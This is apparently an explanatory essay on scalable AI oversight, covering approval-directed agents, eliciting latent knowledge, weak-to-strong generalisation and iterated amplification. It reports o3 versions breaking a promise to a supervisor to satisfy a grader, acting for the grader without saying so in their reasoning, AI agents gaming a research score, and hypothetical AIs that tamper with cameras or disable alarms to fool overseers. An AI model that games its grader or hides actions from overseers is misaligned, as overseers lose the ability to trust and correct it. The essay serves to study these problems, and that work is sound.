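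They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

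The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leaders or, as a control, European law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The experiment relied on implanted beliefs, and these versions had not received the safety training that a released model gets.

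A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader can adopt a new mistake without further training, as soon as it learns that the grader rewards that mistake, whereas a model that has only absorbed its raters' past mistakes will keep repeating them. Christiano's agent Arthur also acts on a prediction of approval, so the quality of its work depends heavily on whose approval it predicts. A program that checks whether code passes a few tests is a much worse overseer than Hugh after an afternoon's thought.

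### Overseers who get worse

The overseer's judgment may also decline while the AI is learning from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how this could become a feedback loop. An alert overseer studies an agent's plan and may refuse it, while a tired one approves it because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts every approval as a success and trains on it, the next version of the agent will write smoother explanations and plans that are easier to skim. Its overseers will have even less reason to read carefully.

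Tiredness causes a shared error, as in the earlier example, because it pushes most overseers towards approval. Collecting more approvals from tired people would not remove that error. The loop as a whole has been argued for but not demonstrated, though there is evidence for parts of it. For example, the paper cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more than less sycophantic ones.

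One proposed remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses them can take a break or change tasks. The planted errors also let the developer measure the overseer's attention without relying on the approvals, but they can only test for mistakes that someone already knows how to make.

### Predicting what the overseer would believe

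Ratings can go wrong in a more basic way when the overseer cannot see the error. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI considers sequences of actions that are too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a security camera would show after each sequence and takes the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict the false video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering.

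The owner would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer such questions on simple cases where people are sure what happened. But two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. A "direct translator" puts what the AI knows into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. In the simple cases, that person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

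Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong in a predictable way. The direct translator agrees with 9,950 of the labels, while the human simulator can agree with all 10,000. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them. Correcting every label would only make the two reporters score equally.

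More cameras would help for a time, but the AI might find plans that fool those too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. This might favour the direct translator, since a human simulator uses only what a person could see. But a human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state to choose at random among the situations that fit the video, which would make its answers vary without making them more honest.

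This is a worst-case thought experiment, and it doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator. In practice, some models learn to avoid the errors in their training labels. But the problem matters for Arthur, which is supposed to predict how Hugh would rate an action if he understood the situation. A human simulator predicts how Hugh would rate it after watching the video. If Hugh never learns about the tampering, Arthur cannot learn the difference from Hugh's actual ratings.

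### Applying approval to the agent's reasoning

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano proposes to address rating errors by having Hugh's approval guide Arthur's reasoning too, so that Arthur would not search for actions that Hugh overrates.

This would help with some of the errors above. An invented statistic in a finished answer might impress Hugh, but he would object to the step in which Arthur invented it. He might also approve of comparing a dozen drafts but not thousands. That limit would avoid most of the damage in the earlier calculation about a hidden flaw that appeals to the overseer.

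Approving each step would help less with flattery. People gave a thumbs-up to replies they liked, and training made similar replies more likely. As far as OpenAI's accounts show, GPT-4o did not search for weaknesses in its users, so there may have been no line of thought for Hugh to reject. Even if the model had reasoned step by step, a step such as "this person seems discouraged, so begin with praise" would look kind, and an overseer who likes flattery would probably approve of it. Approving each step doesn't help if the overseer misjudges the steps in the same way as the result. In the vault, Hugh might also approve of every step he understood and still not know that one of them would disable the camera.

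Christiano's answer also requires the overseer's approval to cover all of the agent's reasoning. The late version of o3 sometimes wrote openly about the grader, for instance about whether it would count an action as a pass. An overseer who read this could mark it down. But on tests designed to reveal such behaviour, the two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined acted to suit the grader more often (39–42% of cases) than they mentioned the grader's preferences in their written reasoning (30–32%). The researchers also cite an Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

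## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

A model that learns from someone's judgments can copy her mistakes, but it can also become more accurate than she is. This is hard to measure with a human supervisor, because on the questions that matter most nobody has better answers to compare with hers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a small language model to supervise a much larger one. They chose tasks with known correct answers, so they could check whether the large model exceeded its supervisor.

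They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers, then had it label new questions, which it sometimes got wrong. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between the teacher and this last model that the student covers:

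$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 60% for the teacher, 75% for the student, and 80% for the large model trained on true labels. The PGR is then $(75-60)/(80-60) = 0.75$. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as the large model trained on true labels.

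### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

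The third task was reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues left the reason open, but in one experiment they first trained the student to continue the conversations in the dataset, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the weak labels had not been enough to bring out what the student could already tell about good replies.

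Another possible reason is that the "true" labels in this task are human choices. A model might have a good idea of which reply is better and still fail to predict which one the raters picked. For the same reason, a PGR of 1 on this task would mean only that the student predicts raters' choices as well as a model trained on those choices, not that it judges replies better than people do.

Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks, but none worked well on all three. One method also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. A chain of models, each teaching a somewhat larger one, helped on chess.

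### How a student can beat its labels

Suppose a well-read new employee has to sort letters into two piles, using examples that a careless clerk has already sorted. She soon realises that one pile is for complaints and the other for thanks. She puts a sarcastic letter of thanks with the complaints, although the clerk has been filing such letters with the thanks. She already knew what a complaint was, so she only needed the clerk's examples to learn that she should separate complaints from thanks.

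Burns and colleagues think that large language models benefit in the same way from their original training. Their largest models could do many of the language tasks after seeing only five correctly answered examples, which is too few to teach a new skill. But these models had read a great deal of human writing, perhaps including questions like those in the test, so the researchers also tried a student that had learned from unlabeled images and had never seen human answers. Its teacher, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it learned from true labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap.

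A teacher can also know things that the student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the models' complementary knowledge to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time could learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. On this explanation, the student adds what the teacher knows to what it already knew.

What the student learns also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. When Burns and colleagues replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because it could find no pattern in the errors to copy. When they built a teacher whose answers the student could easily reproduce, the student hardly improved on it. In an extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to every question, so the student could match its labels by repeating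 that answer. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With a method that rewards the student for confidence, PGR fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. A more accurate teacher is therefore not always a better one, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that developers should choose supervisors by which of their errors the student will inherit.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about tasks with numerical answers:

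$$E_{\text{student}} \le E_{\text{teacher}} - D$$

Each $E$ is a model's average squared error, and $D$ is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and $D$ is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The proof assumes that training finds the pattern of answers closest to the teacher's labels, out of all the patterns the student can learn. If the student can learn the correct pattern, and can also learn any blend of two patterns it can learn, then its error is lower than the teacher's by at least $D$.

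If the student can copy its teacher exactly, $D$ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The student can exceed its teacher only if it fails to reproduce some of the labels it was trained to reproduce. This is a problem for an approval-directed agent, because if it learned to predict its overseer's hasty ratings perfectly, its PGR would be zero. To do better, it has to treat those ratings as imperfect evidence of what she would think on reflection.

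### When the student learns the errors too

When the student was much larger than its teacher, Burns and colleagues often saw its true accuracy rise and then fall before it had trained on all the labels once. Stopping training at the peak raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points on language questions and 5 on reward modelling, but the researchers needed the true answers to find the peak.

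Training on more labels can also remove the student's advantage over its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a large student outperforms a small teacher only when it is trained on a limited amount of the teacher's output. With enough output, the student matches the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in a simple linear model the student outperforms the teacher only when the number of labels is in a middle range. With too few labels it cannot learn the task, and with too many it also learns the teacher's random errors.

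Even ideal timing has limits. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied simple networks in which only the last layer learns. They proved that the student's error cannot be much less than the square of the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived a similar limit from formulas that closely approximate such networks:

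$$E_{\text{student}} \ge E_{\text{teacher}}^{2}$$

On this scale, a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could in principle produce a student with an error of 0.01, while a teacher with an error of 0.9 could not produce one with an error below 0.81. Oliveira and Paquette also showed that, for some targets, a student that stops training at the right time comes within a constant factor of this limit. The student can average out the accidental part of its teacher's error but cannot recover what the teacher was unable to represent. A chain of students can't get below this limit either, according to Medvedev and colleagues.

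However, the students in these proofs start with no knowledge of the task, unlike large language models. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student whose earlier training had narrowed down where to look for the feature that determines the right answer. They proved that this student can find the feature from far fewer examples than the teacher needed. But in their theorem the student doesn't identify the feature any more precisely than the teacher had, so the result better explains how weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has than how a student becomes more accurate than its teacher.

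Recent experiments are more encouraging than the proofs about students that start from nothing. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns to identify the teacher's trustworthy labels and trains the student only on those. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the students matched and sometimes exceeded models trained on true labels. Chains of students, each teaching the next, improved the results further.

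Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the test data differed from the training data, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers. This matters for oversight because people most want a more capable AI's help with problems unlike the ones they have already judged. The paper's remedy is to use several teachers and learn how much weight to give each one.

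### Nine Claude agents work on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to do this training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a small teacher and a student about eight times its size, both openly available Qwen models. The student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

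Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. The agents chose their own experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Without the separate suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving them a fixed workflow also made them less effective.

One of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels by using the student's own opinion. Suppose the untrained student thinks there is an 80% chance that reply A is better, and a teacher that is right 60% of the time picks B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

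$$\frac{0.8\times 0.4}{0.8\times 0.4 + 0.2\times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the student should learn from a label that favours A. The agents' method also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example, and repeats the correction as the student improves.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding tasks (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

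The researchers also adapted the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this result to the model's weak initial preferences between replies. In the example above, if the student had given reply A only a 52% chance, the corrected figure would be 42% and the teacher's label would be kept. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-letter choice, and they suspect that a better way of eliciting its preferences would help.

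The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance somewhat. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test questions also guided their search. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The contest with the two researchers was uneven as well, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were only tuning known methods. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the agents found something useful.

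The agents outperformed Wen, Qiu and colleagues on this task, but the researchers could still evaluate the agents' work. They could understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. The researchers also had a score based on the correct answers.

### Overseers without an answer key

Without correct answers, an overseer cannot calculate a PGR at all. She can measure how often a student agrees with her, but this doesn't show which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose she labels 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. Two students each disagree with her on 25 of them:

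| | Agrees with the overseer | Corrects her mistakes | Adds new mistakes | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 75 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Second student | 75 | 5 | 20 | 45 |

Both students agree with her equally often, although the first is much better than she is and the second is much worse. Burns and colleagues had true labels for all their tasks and checked against them many times while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. A real overseer might have correct answers to easy questions, but she would have to assume that a method that works on those also works on the hard ones.

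A student model may also copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied their teachers' errors less often than smaller students. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Mistakes that most raters share, such as favoring flattery, are especially predictable.

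*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compared training a model on human labels with training it on labels it generated itself. An algorithm searched for a set of these labels that fit together well. Training on this set worked as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels, for checking mathematics answers, spotting misconceptions and comparing chatbot replies. The advantage over human labels was significant on tasks where the model was far better than people. Human labels can therefore limit a model's performance. But labels that fit together may describe something other than what the overseer wants, and she would need some judgment of her own to notice.

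An overseer with a better student still has to decide what to do when it contradicts her. If she always overrules the first student in the table, she gets 60 questions right, as she did alone. If she always defers to it, she gets 75. If an explanation or some other help lets her recognise half of its 20 corrections, and she still rejects its 5 new mistakes, she gets 70 right because she also rejects the other 10 corrections.

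## Iterated amplification: using the AI to build a better overseer

An overseer can benefit from the corrections of an AI that knows more than she does only if something helps her recognise that they are correct. To overcome this limit, Christiano proposes having the AI supply that help. A person with plenty of time, or some assistants, can oversee an agent slightly more capable than she is alone. Copies of that agent then become her assistants, and with their help she can oversee an even more capable agent. Christiano first described this cycle as a way of bootstrapping approval-directed agents, and later developed it under the name iterated amplification.

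Iterated amplification adds little to the setup with Arthur and Hugh. When Hugh rates one of Arthur's actions, he can ask another copy of Arthur questions. Hugh's approval guides that copy too, and he can consult further copies about its answers. He rates only a sample of actions, and Arthur learns from these to predict how he would rate the rest. An untrained Arthur is no use as an adviser, but as Arthur improves, its advice helps Hugh give better ratings, which Arthur then learns from.

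Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) sets the method out as a short program. In outline, it is:

```
agent = an untrained model
repeat:
    overseer = amplify(person, agent)   # the person works with many copies of the agent
    agent = distill(overseer)           # a new model learns from that group
```

The amplified group is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than the person or a single copy of the agent. Distillation trains one fast model to give answers that the group would give or approve of. Only the person's helpers change from round to round. In the first round she ignores them because they are untrained, so the first agent learns from her alone.

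Cotra compares the cycle to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Its network suggests moves, and a search then explores where they lead and usually finds a better move. Training teaches the network to suggest that better move without searching, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

The group grows quickly. If the person always has two helpers, the first agent imitates one person, the second imitates a person with two such helpers, which makes three, and the third imitates seven. As one of Cotra's readers worked out, after $n$ rounds of perfect imitation the agent stands in for

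$$2^{n}-1$$

people. After 20 rounds that is more than a million, though only one person has ever taken part.

### Splitting one hard question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A model trained on people's judgments would copy their mistakes, while training it on how such systems turned out would mean waiting about ten years for each new result.

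The person therefore splits the question. She asks one copy of the agent which design would be more useful, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split again. Usefulness depends partly on how many people would travel, and estimating that requires finding out how many travel now, correcting the counts for errors and projecting the trend. To estimate the construction cost, a copy can look up similar projects and work out how this one differs.

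Suppose a person is choosing between a tram line and a network of fast buses. According to the answers she receives, the tram would attract 10,000 more journeys a day and cost $900 million more over 30 years, or about $8 for each extra journey. Building it would also close two shopping streets for three years. She decides this is too much and chooses the buses. Facts alone can't determine how much an extra journey is worth, so the way she combines the answers also shows the agent something about her values.

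The question and her final answer, without the steps in between, become a training example. After enough examples, the new agent can look at two designs and pick one directly. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own shortcuts instead of repeating her steps. This matters because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. She can now take on a harder question, such as how to plan a region's transport, housing and schools together, because comparing two transport designs is now a single step instead of work for a whole team.

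The teamwork can be inefficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next agent can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, without the rivalries of a human team. But distillation has to lose less ability than amplification gains. If each round of amplification raises ability by 10% and distillation loses 5% of the result, the net gain is 4.5%, and 50 rounds would multiply ability by about nine. If distillation loses 10%, each agent is slightly worse than the last.

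### Keeping the overseer ahead

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. The new agent is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the group that trained it. In Christiano's account, Arthur's decisions are limited by the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. Amplification is supposed to deal with this ceiling by keeping Hugh and his helpers more capable than the Arthur they are training. If they always are, the lesser ability is always Arthur's, and the need for approval doesn't limit its decisions any further. Christiano has accepted that approval might be too limiting on its own but still acceptable as part of this larger scheme.

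Examining everything the agent does would take the whole group far too much work, so Zhu describes random audits with severe penalties. Suppose the group audits 1% of actions and always catches deception when it looks, and a successful deception earns the agent 1 point. The agent then loses points on average by deceiving if the penalty is more than 99 points. If audits catch only half of the deceptions they examine, the penalty has to be more than 199 points, and if they never catch a certain kind of deception, no penalty will deter it.

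The agent's aims also have to stay intact through every round. If each round had a 1% chance of corrupting them, they would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Zhu gives an example of how aims might go wrong even when every helper means well. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, one group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does so by counting each view three times.

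Christiano hopes to prevent this by training agents to be very cautious about whether they are really helping, and to ask their overseer when they are unsure. His intuition is that this caution is simple enough for a machine to learn, and that an agent with some of it would want more, so later rounds would repair the damage instead of adding to it. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan if this intuition were wrong.

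Ordinary mistakes accumulate too. After ten rounds with two helpers each, the agent imitates 1,023 people. If an answer is right only when all of them are right, and each is right 99% of the time, the group will succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. Christiano suggests asking several copies the same question and combining their answers. With three copies and a majority vote at each step, the group would succeed 74% of the time, provided that the copies made their mistakes independently. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, just as raters who all like flattery do. Some inputs would mislead every copy, so Christiano also suggests showing each copy only a small part of the input. This protects the copies from a long, persuasive message, but it also means none of them sees the whole problem.

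### Knowing what the agent knows

An overseer who is more capable than the agent can still misjudge its actions if the agent knows something she doesn't. Christiano gives the example of an agent that defends a computer network. Its overseer gives it a high rating when she believes that nobody has attacked the network, so it looks for actions that will leave her believing this. It could do so by keeping attackers out or by disabling the software that would have reported them.

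The overseer can watch every bit the agent sends and still miss the second plan, because the bits that switch off an alarm may look like routine traffic to her. The agent may know what those bits do, since it was trained on a huge amount of data and may have learned patterns she has never looked for. Informed oversight therefore requires her to learn whatever the agent knows that is relevant to its action, including why it chose that action.

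In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the agent couldn't explain itself. Christiano gave two reasons this might fail. The overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and the agent that proposed it has no incentive to tell her. An agent may also have learned something from a complicated pattern in its data that no short explanation would convey. The overseer can't reject every action she doesn't understand, because any action has some consequences she understands and others she doesn't, so there is no clear line between actions she understands and actions she doesn't.

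Arbital's *Informed oversight* puts the requirement more exactly. Let $y$ be the agent's output, $U(y)$ its true value to the overseer and $B(y)$ the rating she gives it. Her ratings encourage the agent to do its best if the agent cannot predict any error in them, so that by its own estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[U(y)]$$

for every output it might produce. The output with the highest expected rating is then also the one with the highest expected value. In the network example, the agent can predict that she will overrate a disabled alarm, so the two sides are not equal.

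An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail this test. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and shows her only half of the grid. She can solve the puzzle herself, but her solution will probably be different, so she can't easily tell whether the agent's half belongs to a complete one. The agent can fix this by showing her the rest. The problem is harder if she wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The agent could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. An agent that has hidden a message will not reveal it voluntarily, and one purpose of debate between AI systems is to give a rival a reason to reveal it.

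The requirement is demanding, but weaker than knowing the truth. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If all of the AI's evidence points to the left box, an overseer with the same evidence will approve of the left box, and the AI will do as well as it could have by itself, even if the diamond is in the right one. However, if the AI has noticed a scratch on the right box that the overseer hasn't, her approval will lead it to ignore what it knows.

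Arbital considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its output, which would require her to understand how its mind works. As Zhu describes it, Christiano's plan is to train the agent to answer questions about its reasoning in as much detail as the overseer wants, much as a tax auditor questions a company about its expenses. False explanations should be hard to keep consistent under this questioning. But Zhu says that being able to describe any piece of reasoning in terms a person can follow is a major open problem. Versions of o3 that acted to suit their grader without mentioning it illustrate the difficulty.

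### Yudkowsky's bureaucracy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) intersperses his objections with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what the group would look like without distillation. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass work on to one another, none of them with any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky named this the Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole produces fluent Chinese replies.

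Searle argued that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese, and that this is a problem for Christiano's proposal. If a system can have an understanding that none of its members has, their good intentions may not affect what it does. The man cannot use the room's understanding of Chinese for his own purposes. Likewise, kind and honest people who each operate one part of a huge computer cannot make its program kind, because they don't know what the program is doing.

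Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but said his argument had never assumed that they do. He thinks a system turns against its users only when some process inside it is searching for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without creating one, and repeat. He conceded that if combining them did create such a process, "we're back to square one."

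To test whether a group like this could do difficult work, Yudkowsky imagined a team whose members begin the day knowing only arithmetic, are bright enough to learn algebra by evening, and then run out of time. He asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and it helps to know how the slope of the error changes as those numbers change. For a network with a million numbers, the full table of these changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods use the information in the table without writing it out.

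Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday comparison would let someone who doesn't know calculus use the idea in a design. He expected the team to succeed only if its members, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer, blindly carried out the steps of a cleverer program. Both the intelligence and the aims would then belong to that program.

Christiano suggested running the experiment, though not with this example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the AI of 2018. That is no longer true, since the nine Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training invented better training methods in five days. Their result doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because he doubted that a team could do able work if its members weren't able researchers, and each of these agents already was one before it joined the team.

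Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can split up thinking. If a mathematician's insight breaks down into many steps that novices can check, the novices can also see whether someone is using the insight for good or ill. If it doesn't, the group either fails to reach the insight or reaches it in a way that nobody in the group understands.

### What unlimited thinking time could achieve

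Yudkowsky also asked how the group would know that it was improving. He described a Go program that finds a somewhat better move each time it repeats its calculation, but only up to a point. Its designers train a second program to produce the result of 100 repetitions directly, and then run it for 200 more. This doesn't help once the repetitions have stopped improving the move. AlphaGo's training could use the rules of Go to determine who had won, while amplification has only the opinion reached after all the extra thinking.

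Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than a process that would "let the human think for arbitrarily long." He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions humanity faces, even if each person has only a short time.

Amplification therefore raises Arthur's limit but does not remove it. The original limit was what Hugh would think of an action after a few hours. The new one is what Hugh would think after as long as he liked, and no number of copies or rounds can take Arthur past that. How much higher the new limit is depends on the subject. The rules of Go contain all the information needed to judge a move, so a professional with unlimited time could in principle work through every continuation and see that Move 37 was strong. But a chemist cannot work out by thought alone whether a new drug damages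 the liver. She needs a trial, and the agent has to wait for the results.

Even with unlimited time to think, an overseer might also fail to reach the truth. For example, if the first round adds 10 points of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Every copy that imitates Hugh also has any blind spot he would never notice, however long he thought. Steven Byrnes's worry about ideas the overseer has no concepts for remains too, unless people can build up those concepts in small steps.

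Yudkowsky was willing to trust a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But in the version of the plan he had heard, each simulated person worked for only one day, because training needs many examples and nobody could collect enough of people working for a month. A million separate days of work are not equivalent to one very long life, because a mathematician who has spent years on a problem has a feel for it that she could hardly write down for a stranger to absorb in a few hours.

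### Imitation or approval

The idea of imitating people exactly attracted Yudkowsky to the plan, because an exact copy of a good person would also be good. He contrasted this with training a model to pass a test. Someone who asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can check that it does so, but will probably not notice if it also makes the computer's memory transmit mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would not add such a feature. However, he thought that imitating people this well would take a superintelligence, which is what the plan was supposed to make safe.

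Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was relying instead on informed oversight to catch the hidden feature, and on further training to stop the agent from behaving badly in rare situations. He wrote that if either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach could not work. They also discussed speed. One method of finding a trustworthy model, by comparing a million of them, would make the system a million times slower. Yudkowsky could have accepted a system 20 times slower than its rivals, but Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

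*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares imitation with approval as ways of distilling the amplified group. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the group's answers. With perfect training, the result would be an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so every idea in it would come from a person. In approval-based amplification, the model learns to give answers that the group rates highly. The result would be a tree in which people alternate with models, each optimizing for the approval of the person it advises. Hubinger considers it much harder to guarantee that this second tree is safe, because someone would have to predict the behaviour of every model in it.

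Training on approval could produce a more capable system than training on imitation. If people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, a model trained on approval can offer ideas that no person would have thought of. A model may also learn faster from ratings than from examples. Imitation would fall short if hard problems require flashes of insight that no tree of people could reproduce.

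The same training rewards a model for fooling the person who rates it. Hubinger expects this could make the model more likely to hide facts or make its inner workings harder to inspect. Some of its ideas might sound convincing but turn out to be worthless. Developers will notice the ideas that fail quickly, but if an idea takes years to fail, approval will look like the better method until then. Hubinger would also have the group estimate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and train the model to lower that estimate. This might make the model safer or only teach it to look safer.

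Hubinger mentions a way to make the two methods equivalent. The person could decide what she would have done before seeing the model's answer, and then rate the answer by how close it comes. This removes the danger of approval, because the model would gain nothing by persuading her of something else. The rule also removes the advantage of approval, because a better idea than hers would not earn a higher rating.

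### Tests on puzzles and novels

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle, using a short hand-written program as the overseer. In one puzzle, a table maps each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the agent has to find where a number ends up after many moves. To find where 7 goes after 40 moves, the overseer asks one copy of the agent where it goes after 20, then asks another copy where the resulting number goes after 20 more. The program could split questions, look up single moves and combine answers, but the agent had to do everything else.

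The agent learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. The loop can therefore build an ability without anyone supplying answers to the hard questions. But the puzzles were easy to split, as the researchers acknowledged, and each had one right answer, so the experiment could not show whether repeated training preserves an agent's aims. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from people.

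That came three years later with *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which used GPT-3 to summarise novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 at a time, so the researchers cut each book into short passages and had the model summarise every passage. The model then summarised those summaries, roughly a dozen at a time, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts at each level. They could supervise the summary of a book without reading the book, because they read the model's earlier summaries instead. Without those summaries, each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much.

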